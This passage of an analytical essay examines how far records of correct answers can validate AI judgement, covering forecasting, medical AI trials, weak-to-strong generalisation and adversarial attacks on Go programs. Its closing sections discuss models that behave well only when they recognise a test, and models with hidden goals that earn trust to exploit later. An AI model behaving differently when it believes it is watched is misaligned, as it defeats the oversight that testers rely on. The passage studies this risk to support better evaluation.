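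This is encouraging because people took something from a network's internal activity and used it in positions they had not seen. It also avoids the main obstacle to imitative generalisation, which needs the knowledge in a form that somebody can write down or annotate. But the study had only four players and no control group that studied AlphaZero's moves without the selection by concept, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. The players were also among the best in the world at a game they had studied since childhood, so the result may not carry over to people who lack an expert's knowledge of patterns.

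The grandmasters' scores measured their agreement with AlphaZero. That was a sensible measure because AlphaZero's results against other programs had already shown that it plays far better than any person, so the teaching did not have to establish that its moves were good. But if AlphaZero had misjudged a type of position, the same method could have taught the grandmasters its mistake, and their scores would have risen just as much.

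Teaching people a concept from the model helps validate its judgement only if they then do better on a measure that doesn't come from the model. Chess players can test what they learned in a tournament. Doctors who learned a new pattern from a network could test it on scans of patients whose diagnosis was later confirmed. A researcher who learned an AI's sense of which safety projects are promising would have no such test for years, and might find the AI's judgements more convincing simply because they had learned to share them.

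## How much does a record of correct answers show?

Black-box validation relies on records like AlphaZero's wins against other programs. How much such a record shows depends on how many cases it covers and how the tester chose them.

The method works for any kind of judge. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, discuss economists who use AI to generate hypotheses from text and images. They argue that evidence for a hypothesis has to come from held-out data, which played no part in producing the hypothesis. Researchers who follow this rule can apply the same standard whether a hypothesis came from an expert's intuition or a language model. The fingerprint studies tested people in much the same way.

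A record of correct answers is much stronger evidence when the checked answers are chosen at random. Suppose a model labels a million newspaper articles and experts check a random 1,000 of them. The error rate in the sample is roughly the rate to expect in the rest, however biased the model is. Dell and Rambachan note that without a random sample, researchers have to rely on assumptions about how the model behaves in different settings.

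### What an error-free test rules out

Suppose a judge is wrong on a fraction p of some population of cases, and a tester draws n cases from it independently. The chance that the judge makes no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate reasonably compatible with a perfect score, the tester can look for the p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

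When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

If a judge makes no errors in 300 cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 1%. A judge with a higher error rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below 1%. The result is consistent with both a perfect judge and one that is wrong once in every 100 cases. If a tester tries 100 useless judges and keeps the one with the best score, that score is much weaker evidence.

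If people can tolerate only one error in a million, they need about three million cases without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 4.7 million cases in total. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around one per 100 million hours of operation, which he considers currently impossible for AI components. Even if a component reached that rate, demonstrating it with a failure-free record would take 300 million hours. That is about 34,000 years for one machine, or more than three years for a fleet of 10,000, without any software change that might affect reliability.

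The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred scans from 30 patients contain less information than 300 scans from 300 patients, because a network that misreads one scan of a tumour will probably misread another scan of the same tumour. The limit applies only to the population the tester sampled, so a limit calculated from one hospital's scans does not directly apply to another hospital.

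### Scoring probabilities

A count of errors doesn't show how sure the judge was. If the judge states probabilities, a tester can also check its calibration, but this takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated judge gave 20 events an 80% chance each, anywhere from 14 to 18 of them could easily happen.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines accuracy and confidence in one number:

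B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here pᵢ is the stated probability that event i will happen, and oᵢ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters each answer ten yes-or-no questions and get eight right. The cautious one is 80% confident in every answer, and the bold one is 99% confident.

| | Cautious (80%) | Bold (99%) |
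| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for eight right answers | 8 × 0.2² = 0.32 | 8 × 0.01² = 0.0008 |
| Penalty for two wrong answers | 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 | 2 × 0.99² = 1.9602 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.196 |

The two forecasters were right equally often, but the bold one scored worse because of its two confident mistakes. Someone deciding how much to bet on the next answer would do better with the cautious one.

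Like Cooke's score for experts, the Brier score rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but says q expects a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A useful forecaster also has to give higher probabilities on days when it rains than on days when it doesn't.

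A record can also improve a judge's probabilities. Analysts can fit a curve that converts the stated probabilities into the frequencies observed so far, then apply it to new forecasts, without knowing why the judge was too confident or not confident enough. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), a summary of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that this improved AI forecasters' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

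### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses a record to attach a set of possible answers to each new case. For a network that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs, it works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of how badly an answer fits a case, such as 1 minus the probability the network gives that answer.
2. Take n held-out cases with known diagnoses and calculate the measure for each correct diagnosis.
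3. Sort these n numbers from low to high. If α is the share of misses people will tolerate, the threshold is the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis whose measure is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 held-out cases and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the 90th number. If that number is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis that the network gives a probability of at least 15%. One patient's set might contain only eczema, while another's might contain eczema, psoriasis and ringworm.

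The set will contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. The proof requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means that all 100 cases were equally likely to come in any order. The measure for the new patient's correct diagnosis is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside), so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which would put the diagnosis in the set. The proof makes no assumptions about how the network works, so the guarantee holds even for a poor network, though its sets will be larger.

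The 90% is an average over patients and over the possible choices of held-out cases. Suppose nine patients in ten have common conditions, and their sets contain the correct diagnosis 95% of the time. The tenth has a rare condition, and sets for such patients contain the correct diagnosis only 45% of the time. The overall figure is 90%, but a doctor who trusts the set for a patient with a rare condition will be wrong more often than not. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish how reliable the set is for any single patient. It also stops holding if the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, for example because the clinic has bought a different camera.

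### Choosing the real result

Language models already have records on judgements for which they gave no reasons. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested whether models could tell how an experiment had turned out. They took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and made a second version of each with the same background and methods but a different result, such as a decrease instead of an increase. The benchmark, BrainBench, had 200 such pairs written by experts.

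The models did not write an answer. The researchers calculated each version's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model found the text:

PPL(X) = exp[−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)],

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it, and t is the number of tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. This is close to a pure tacit judgement, because it consists of nothing except the probabilities the model learned.

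The models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Human accuracy was 66.2% when only answers from people in the top 20% for self-reported expertise on the item were counted. The models also tended to be more accurate when the difference in perplexity was larger. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, but it is weaker than calibration in the usual sense because a difference in perplexity isn't a stated probability.

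The models could have done well because the abstracts were in their training data. Luo and colleagues looked for a sign of memorisation, which is that a model predicts a passage much better than the passage's general complexity would suggest. The Gettysburg Address showed this sign, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. The check is weak, because in models with known training data it barely distinguished articles they were trained on from other articles. The better evidence is that a small model also did better than the experts after the researchers trained it from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding preprints and the test items.

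A model might also detect the editing without knowing any neuroscience. When the researchers showed models only the sentences that differed, accuracy fell sharply, so the models were using information from the rest of the abstract, but the drop doesn't show what kind of information. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on backwards text also did very well on BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners that don't depend on the structure of human language.

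The experiment is good evidence that models can pick the real result out of two versions of a published abstract. Predicting the outcome of a planned experiment could be harder, because researchers write an abstract's background when they already know the result, and what they choose to mention may hint at it. The models also tended to find the same items difficult. Item difficulty correlated at 0.75 between models but only 0.15 between models and people, so agreement among several models adds less evidence than it seems to.

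### Predicting which research idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set a task closer to a research director's. The system was given descriptions of two ideas for reaching the same goal and had to predict which would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. The ideas and results came from conference papers. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, let it search earlier literature, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea dated from after the model's training data ended.

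The model was right on 77% of the pairs of ideas. Before the extra training it scored a little over 51%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That description slightly understates the score, because they asked each question twice, once with the ideas in each order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%.

The training that worked used only the outcomes. When the researchers instead trained the model on its own written reasoning that had led to correct predictions, it scored about 48%. They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound even when the prediction was right. Like a person, the model could apparently learn which ideas tend to work without learning to explain why.

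The comparison with people is less conclusive. Five researchers in natural language processing (NLP) judged each of 45 pairs from their field. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). A gap of seven pairs could plausibly be luck. The human score was 60% when only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, was counted.

Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 33 pairs involving ideas that had never appeared online, so the model could not have read the results. It got 63.6% right. This is the cleanest test of the system but also the smallest, and the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes both the 50% expected from guessing and the 77% from the main test.

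A follow-up suggests that such a record depends heavily on which cases are tested. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on outcomes from public leaderboards. Training raised its score on 869 NLP pairs from 20% to 77%, but it scored only 46% on 705 pairs from other fields with results published in 2024 or later. Some of the drop may be due to contamination, because the NLP pairs were not limited to recent papers and the model's original training data may have included the results. But GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, also fell from 61% to 46%, so the new pairs may simply be harder. The 705 pairs also provide less evidence than 705 independent cases would, because they came from only 46 leaderboards and the same idea can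 appear in many pairs.

Mule and colleagues also trained versions of the model to write out their reasoning, rewarding them mainly for correct predictions. One version chose correctly on 71% of the NLP pairs but often gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Someone judging this model by its arguments would have underrated it.

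### Forecasting events

Questions about the future are a good way to avoid contamination. When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a continuing test of AI forecasters, it noted that the answers can't be in the training data because nobody knows them when the forecasts are made. Tests on past events are much riskier, because a search engine may return an article with the wrong date and a model can't reliably ignore what it learned in training. According to *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, several early claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters came from tests on past events.

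From January to April 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 AI bots forecast 297 events. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. To compare the bots with the professionals, Metaculus formed a team of the bots that did best on the other questions and combined their forecasts. This avoided choosing bots that had merely been lucky on the 99 shared questions.

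The bot team finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had been about 20 points behind. In 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. The tournament showed that a team of good bots was close to a team of very good people, but did not establish that they were equal.

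AI systems did better in later results. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own set of questions. In September an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that tournament results like these are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

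These records mostly cover events that resolve within months and have a clear public outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that nobody has yet shown that AI forecasters are as good at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

AI forecasts also rely less on tacit judgement than the BrainBench choices do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* attributes much of the AIs' advantage to explicit work, such as looking up how often similar events have happened. A user could check some of that work, but the tournaments score only the probabilities, not any written analysis behind them.

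### A trial with patients

The strongest test of an AI's judgement may be to use it and see what happens to people. The MASAI trial did this for breast cancer screening in Sweden. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each one. The software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that the software also supported the radiologists' own decisions.

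*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews results showing that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%). The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The trial followed the women after screening and counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't show how many were missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was not unacceptably worse, but it doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5% of all cancers diagnosed at screening or before the next one, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure. Both procedures correctly cleared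 98.5% of women without cancer.

The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. This is a reasonable inference, but only longer follow-up could confirm it.

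MASAI validated a workflow in which radiologists still read every mammogram, so its results don't show how well the software would do alone. An AI's accuracy by itself can also be a poor guide to how well people do when they use it. Sánchez describes a trial with written diagnostic cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors who could consult it scored 76%, and doctors who couldn't scored 74%.

The trial's record also covers only version 1.7 of the software. On a collection of past mammograms, a newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version may well be better, but MASAI did not test it. A clinic that installed it under the same reading rule would also change which women's mammograms a second radiologist reads.

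## Does a record on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

A record can contain only questions that somebody could check. People most need to rely on a tacit judgement when they can't check it, so they have to assume that the judge does as well on those questions as on the ones in its record. While debating Paul Christiano's idea of universality, he and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, discussed when this assumption is safe.

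Christiano thought a reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". Suppose Ramanujan senses that certain formulas are true, and whenever someone finds a proof, it shows he was right. Anyone who has seen this happen has good reason to believe his next formula of that kind, even without knowing where his sense comes from. Trusting the intuition is harder to justify when it also suggests things that nobody can prove. Christiano thought ordinary probabilistic reasoning could still justify trusting it, as long as "this process outputs true statements" was more plausible at the start than "this process outputs true statements just in the cases I can check".

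Dai objected that this is a low bar. If the first hypothesis starts only slightly ahead, the second may keep a probability of almost 50% no matter how long the record gets. He thought that was unsafe, especially in a scheme that relies on such probabilities many times.

### Why more successes don't settle it

Call the hypothesis that the judge is right everywhere A, and the hypothesis that it is right only where people can check B. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after seeing the record:

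P(A | record) / P(B | record) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(record | A) / P(record | B)].

Under both hypotheses, every checked answer will be right, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of A will, after a million correct answers, still think there is a 25% chance that A is false.

The record does rule out other hypotheses. Suppose the person also starts with a 60% suspicion that the judge is just guessing the answers to yes-or-no questions:

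| Hypothesis | Before any checks | After 10 right answers | After 1,000 right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right everywhere (A) | 30% | 74.9% | 75% |
| Right only where people can check (B) | 10% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Guessing | 60% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

Ten checks raise confidence in A from 30% to nearly 75%, and the next 990 add almost nothing.

Dai's point about repetition matters more when a project relies on many judges than when it relies on one judge many times. If a project uses ten different judges, each with an independent 25% chance of failing on questions nobody can check, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 6%. If it uses one such judge ten times, the chance that the judge is sound is still 75%. Amplification trains a new model in every round, so it is closer to the case of ten judges, though models trained in similar ways would probably share some faults.

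Christiano asked where the 50% came from. It was a worst case rather than an estimate, since nothing in his argument required the two hypotheses to start so close together. He also replied that a process that is right only in the checked cases is probably not catastrophic. He was more worried about a process with goals of its own, which gives true answers to earn people's trust and later exploits it. Its answers would not reveal those goals, so people would need to know what was going on inside it. This distinction between ordinary errors and disasters is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who needs the unchecked answer to be right.

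### What could change the odds

One reason to favour A is that it is simpler. Under B, the judge can answer correctly but also follows some rule about when to stop doing so. If each extra bit needed to state that rule halves B's prior probability, a ten-bit rule makes the prior odds about 1,000 to 1 in favour of A. This argument is persuasive for Ramanujan. Whether people could check one of his formulas depended partly on which methods of proof other mathematicians had found, and it would be odd if his sense of numbers had depended on that.

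The argument that a good record on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones is weaker for a trained model, because training rewards answers that people or programs can check. The model might also be right on questions that resemble its training examples and unreliable elsewhere, which is about as simple an explanation of its record as being right everywhere. Its record would still be excellent, because the questions with plenty of good examples are mostly the ones people know how to answer. This seems a more likely way for a record to mislead than a model detecting whether anyone can check its answers.

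Evidence about the model's internals could also distinguish between the hypotheses. A finding 20 times as likely under A as under B would turn odds of 3 to 1 in favor of A into 60 to 1, leaving B a probability of less than 2%. However, current methods for reading internals rarely give evidence that strong.

Delayed checks are more practical. Suppose a judge answers ten yes-or-no questions that nobody can settle at the time, and all ten answers later prove right. This result is certain if the judge is always right even where people can't check, but has a chance of only 1 in 1,024 if the judge guesses there. Odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the first explanation therefore become about 3,000 to 1. Ramanujan passed a similar test, because later mathematicians proved most of the formulas he had left without proof.

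But a delayed check covers only questions that someone eventually settles, so a judge could still be unreliable on the ones that stay open. A developer may also have replaced a model long before anyone knows whether its research advice was good. If questions can be checked but are too expensive to check routinely, it is better to check a random sample and use the results to estimate how reliable the judge is on the rest.

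### X-rays from the wrong hospital

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) built similar ones to find out what such networks learn. Many of the earlier groups had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative X-rays from another, and DeGrave and colleagues copied this design. Their positive images came from a collection of 408, gathered mainly from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images from about 112,000 X-rays taken at a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, would therefore predict the diagnosis.

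The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks showed the same drop. It also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so Spanish cases that were milder or not visible on an X-ray did not explain the drop.

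DeGrave and colleagues then mapped which parts of each image influenced the network. The maps often highlighted the small markers that label the left or right side of the body, and the style of these markers differed between the image sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image, the odds of COVID-19 that the network gave rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell nearly 300-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

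Testing at other hospitals exposed this shortcut, but such testing can miss others. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If men are more likely than women to test positive at both the old and new hospitals, a network that relies on sex will do better than chance at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) found that even an image's contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts. These depend on the machine and its settings and, unlike a marker, can't be cropped out.

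In Bayesian terms, more X-rays from the same source don't change the odds between "detects COVID-19" and "detects the source", just as more checked answers didn't change the odds between A and B. A good result at a hospital with different machines and markers shifts them toward "detects COVID-19". So the variety of cases matters more than their number when judging whether a record carries over.

Researchers have also tried to stop networks from learning shortcuts. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) describes a network that receives both the X-ray and data on where radiologists looked. The gaze data may steer the network away from markers in the corner, but also away from real signs of disease that radiologists have never noticed.

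### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. These opponents could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its internal settings.

The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the rules it had trained on. This worked only when KataGo searched very little. After the researchers blocked that method, a second opponent learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Both opponents lose to amateurs. Human experts also learned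 the ring method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that remedy and two others:

- **Training on known ring positions.** The updated program defended well against the original attack. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that made a larger ring, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo searched very deeply. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.
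- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final program lost only a few per cent of games against the attacks it had trained on. A new attacker that used less than 5% as much computing power in training beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search depth.
- **A different kind of network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program on another architecture, and ring attacks beat it too.

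The new rings differed from the old ones, but a person can defend against all of them about equally well. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning how to defend against rings in general.

KataGo's record was genuine, and it still predicts very well how KataGo will do against people who play normally. It fails as a guide to games against the attackers because they searched for positions that KataGo misjudges, and you can't tell much from a low average error rate about what such a search will find.

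The same thing can happen without an adversary. Suppose an AI agent writes thousands of research proposals and keeps the one that a second model rates highest. This selects for good proposals, but also for proposals that the second model overrates. Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar when developers train research agents for human approval, because the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge that reliably rates ordinary proposals may therefore be unreliable on the winner of a large search.

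Unfamiliar cases can cause errors even when nobody searches for them. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested language models on chess positions that varied in how closely they resembled the models' likely training data. Play got steadily worse as the positions became less familiar. In the least familiar positions, one model lost the equivalent of a knight or bishop per move on average. Its average loss there was about 16 times as large as in familiar positions with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times as large with moderate reasoning. The paper takes this as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. That may be too strong, because the ratio would also rise if reasoning reduced losses in both groups, but by a larger proportion in familiar positions.

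### Measuring how far judgement carries

Nobody can directly measure accuracy on questions without known answers, but researchers can set up a similar problem in which they do know the answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI by letting a weak model stand in for the human supervisor:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
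2. The small model labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a large model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the large model scores 75% after learning from the weak model's labels, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means that the mistakes in the weak model's labels did not lower the large model's score.

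The large models almost always did better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues think this is possible because a large model has already learned a good deal about the task from its general training, so the labels only have to show it which parts of that knowledge to use.

The size of the improvement varied greatly by task. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half the performance gap. Adding an incentive for models to trust their own confident predictions raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student. The share was close to zero on chess puzzles with the weakest supervisors, and only about 10% for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Predicting preferences is the closest of the three to a fuzzy judgement, so the good results on standard tasks are a poor basis for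 optimism about research advice.

The large models also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the chatbot task, when the supervisor was much weaker, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by about 0.05, but finding that moment required knowing the correct answers. However, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones.

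Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiment may be easier than the real problem. A future model will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, so it could learn to report what a person would conclude instead of what is true, like the bad reporter in the story of the stolen diamond. Their large models were also trained on vast amounts of human writing, which contains good answers to the tasks, but no such writing exists for questions that people have never been able to answer.

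Later work has made the conditions clearer. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR fell steadily in an image-recognition test as the gap between supervisor and student widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the supervisor must generalise well and be well calibrated. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model and tests on hundreds of partly trained models to argue that the effect depends on what the student learned beforehand. If so, weak supervision can draw out only the good judgement that a model already has on a question.

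AI agents have since worked on this problem too. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week adapting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with two small models. Anthropic then gave the task to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could test their ideas on a server that scored them. They reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production. Apparently, a method can score almost perfectly on a measure of generalisation and still fail in a new setting.

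A later project did better. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its research agents had found training methods that reduce common faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in an audit based on longer conversations. These checks are useful, but they all measure transfer from one checkable setting to another. PGR has the same limit, because calculating the ceiling and the student's score requires correct answers.

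### Training on a substitute task

Developers could choose a checkable task that seems to need the same skills as the uncheckable one. Bowkis and colleagues call the checkable task a training proxy and the uncheckable one the true task. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Both seem to require an understanding of what drives a model's behaviour, so skill at predicting results might carry over to designing experiments. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, a model could predict their results perfectly and still know little about honesty.

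For the plan to work, success on the proxy task has to correlate with success on the true task, and both that correlation and the model's skill have to persist from training to real use. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the shift to real use, since developers can keep training the model on data from it. They worry more about the correlation, because nobody can measure it without a way to evaluate the true task.

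Language models write well, which is a fuzzy task, but this is little evidence for the view that training on more checkable tasks will also produce good judgement where human feedback is unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can tell good writing from bad, so developers could train models for it directly. The small research-idea predictor did poorly outside natural language processing, which suggests that skill may not spread far even between checkable tasks.

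Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying this link using tasks that are hard for some people but have known answers. Non-experts could supervise a model on questions that experts can judge, or researchers could use projects completed after the model's training data ended. They could then train models on different proxies and see which models do best on the true task.

Failure in such experiments would be stronger evidence than success. A proxy that doesn't improve judgement when experts can check the result is unlikely to improve it when they can't. If the proxy succeeds, Dai's objection applies again, because the proxy may work only in fields that have experts. Success in many different fields would make that limitation less plausible, just as success at many different hospitals would for an X-ray classifier.

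Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this sort of work. He thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. AI systems could automate that part first and run a huge number of experiments on how models generalise, which would help people evaluate the more conceptual work.

### When checking the answer is dangerous

Some judgements could be tested directly, but the test would be too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of UK AISI's alignment team, calls such tasks unsafe to verify and describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not predict what it does in a person.

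Companies can often train an AI for commercial tasks in stages. The AI could first trade with imaginary money, then with real money, and later try to increase the value of a whole business. Each stage is riskier than the last but gives more direct feedback. Even a task that seems fuzzy, such as writing a document about company culture, may eventually affect profits. Research on making AI more capable is similar, because a good idea sooner or later improves a benchmark score.

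The most direct test of a judgement that a superintelligent system is safe would be to release the system. This would distinguish hypothesis A from B, but people are trying to avoid releasing it when B is true. If the judgement is wrong, the test causes the catastrophe, and nobody may be left to learn from it. Asking people whether the research looks good avoids this risk, but it doesn't test whether the system is safe.

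Increasing capability in small steps could help. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps to assess a successor that is only slightly more capable. A commenter on the AISI note finds it reassuring that progress so far has been fast but continuous, with small gaps between releases. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training a chain of models, each supervised by the one before. The chain clearly helped on chess puzzles, helped slightly on language tasks, and made no difference on the chatbot task.

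Dai's worry about repetition also applies to small steps. If each step has an independent 2% chance of an undetected failure, the chance that 50 steps all succeed is about 36%. The plan needs either very reliable steps or a way to catch mistakes before later steps build on them.

### When the model recognises a test

A test can mislead even if its questions are exactly right, because the model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Researchers call this knowledge evaluation awareness. Test designers can alert the model by accident. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which the model under test can see. They add that models can recognise an author from subtle clues, so a model might also recognise a test from details no human reviewer would think to check.

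The Jacobian lens experiments gave some direct evidence that recognition affects results, since a model sometimes behaved worse in a safety test once researchers had removed the signs of it. A simple calculation shows how far a record could mislead. Suppose a model always behaves well when it thinks it is taking a test and misbehaves at a rate m when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises a share r of tests and mistakes a share f of real situations for tests, then

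failure rate in tests = (1 − r)m, and failure rate in real use = (1 − f)m.

If a model recognises 90% of tests, mistakes 10% of real use for a test, and fails only when it thinks the situation is real, 10% of the time, then it fails 1% of tests and 9% of the time in real use. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1% more precisely. A clean record on 300 tests would normally put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%. But if the model recognised 270 of them, only the other 30 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the upper limit on its failure rate in those situations is nearly 10%.

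Testers therefore need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use as well as during tests. A model that always suspects a test would have an accurate record, because r and f would be equal. Testers can't easily correct the score afterwards, because small differences in how many tests the model recognised can change m greatly. For a model that fails 0.1% of tests, m is 10% if it recognised 99% of them and 100% if it recognised 99.9%. Few methods of detecting recognition are likely to be accurate enough to distinguish these two cases, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

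A model could do this without scheming. It may have learned to take more care with questions that look like an exam, just as a learner driver checks the mirrors more often with an examiner in the car. But the ability to recognise tests also weakens the argument that B is less likely because it needs an extra rule. A model that already distinguishes tests from real use has most of that rule, so "reliable when tested" may be hardly more complicated than "reliable".

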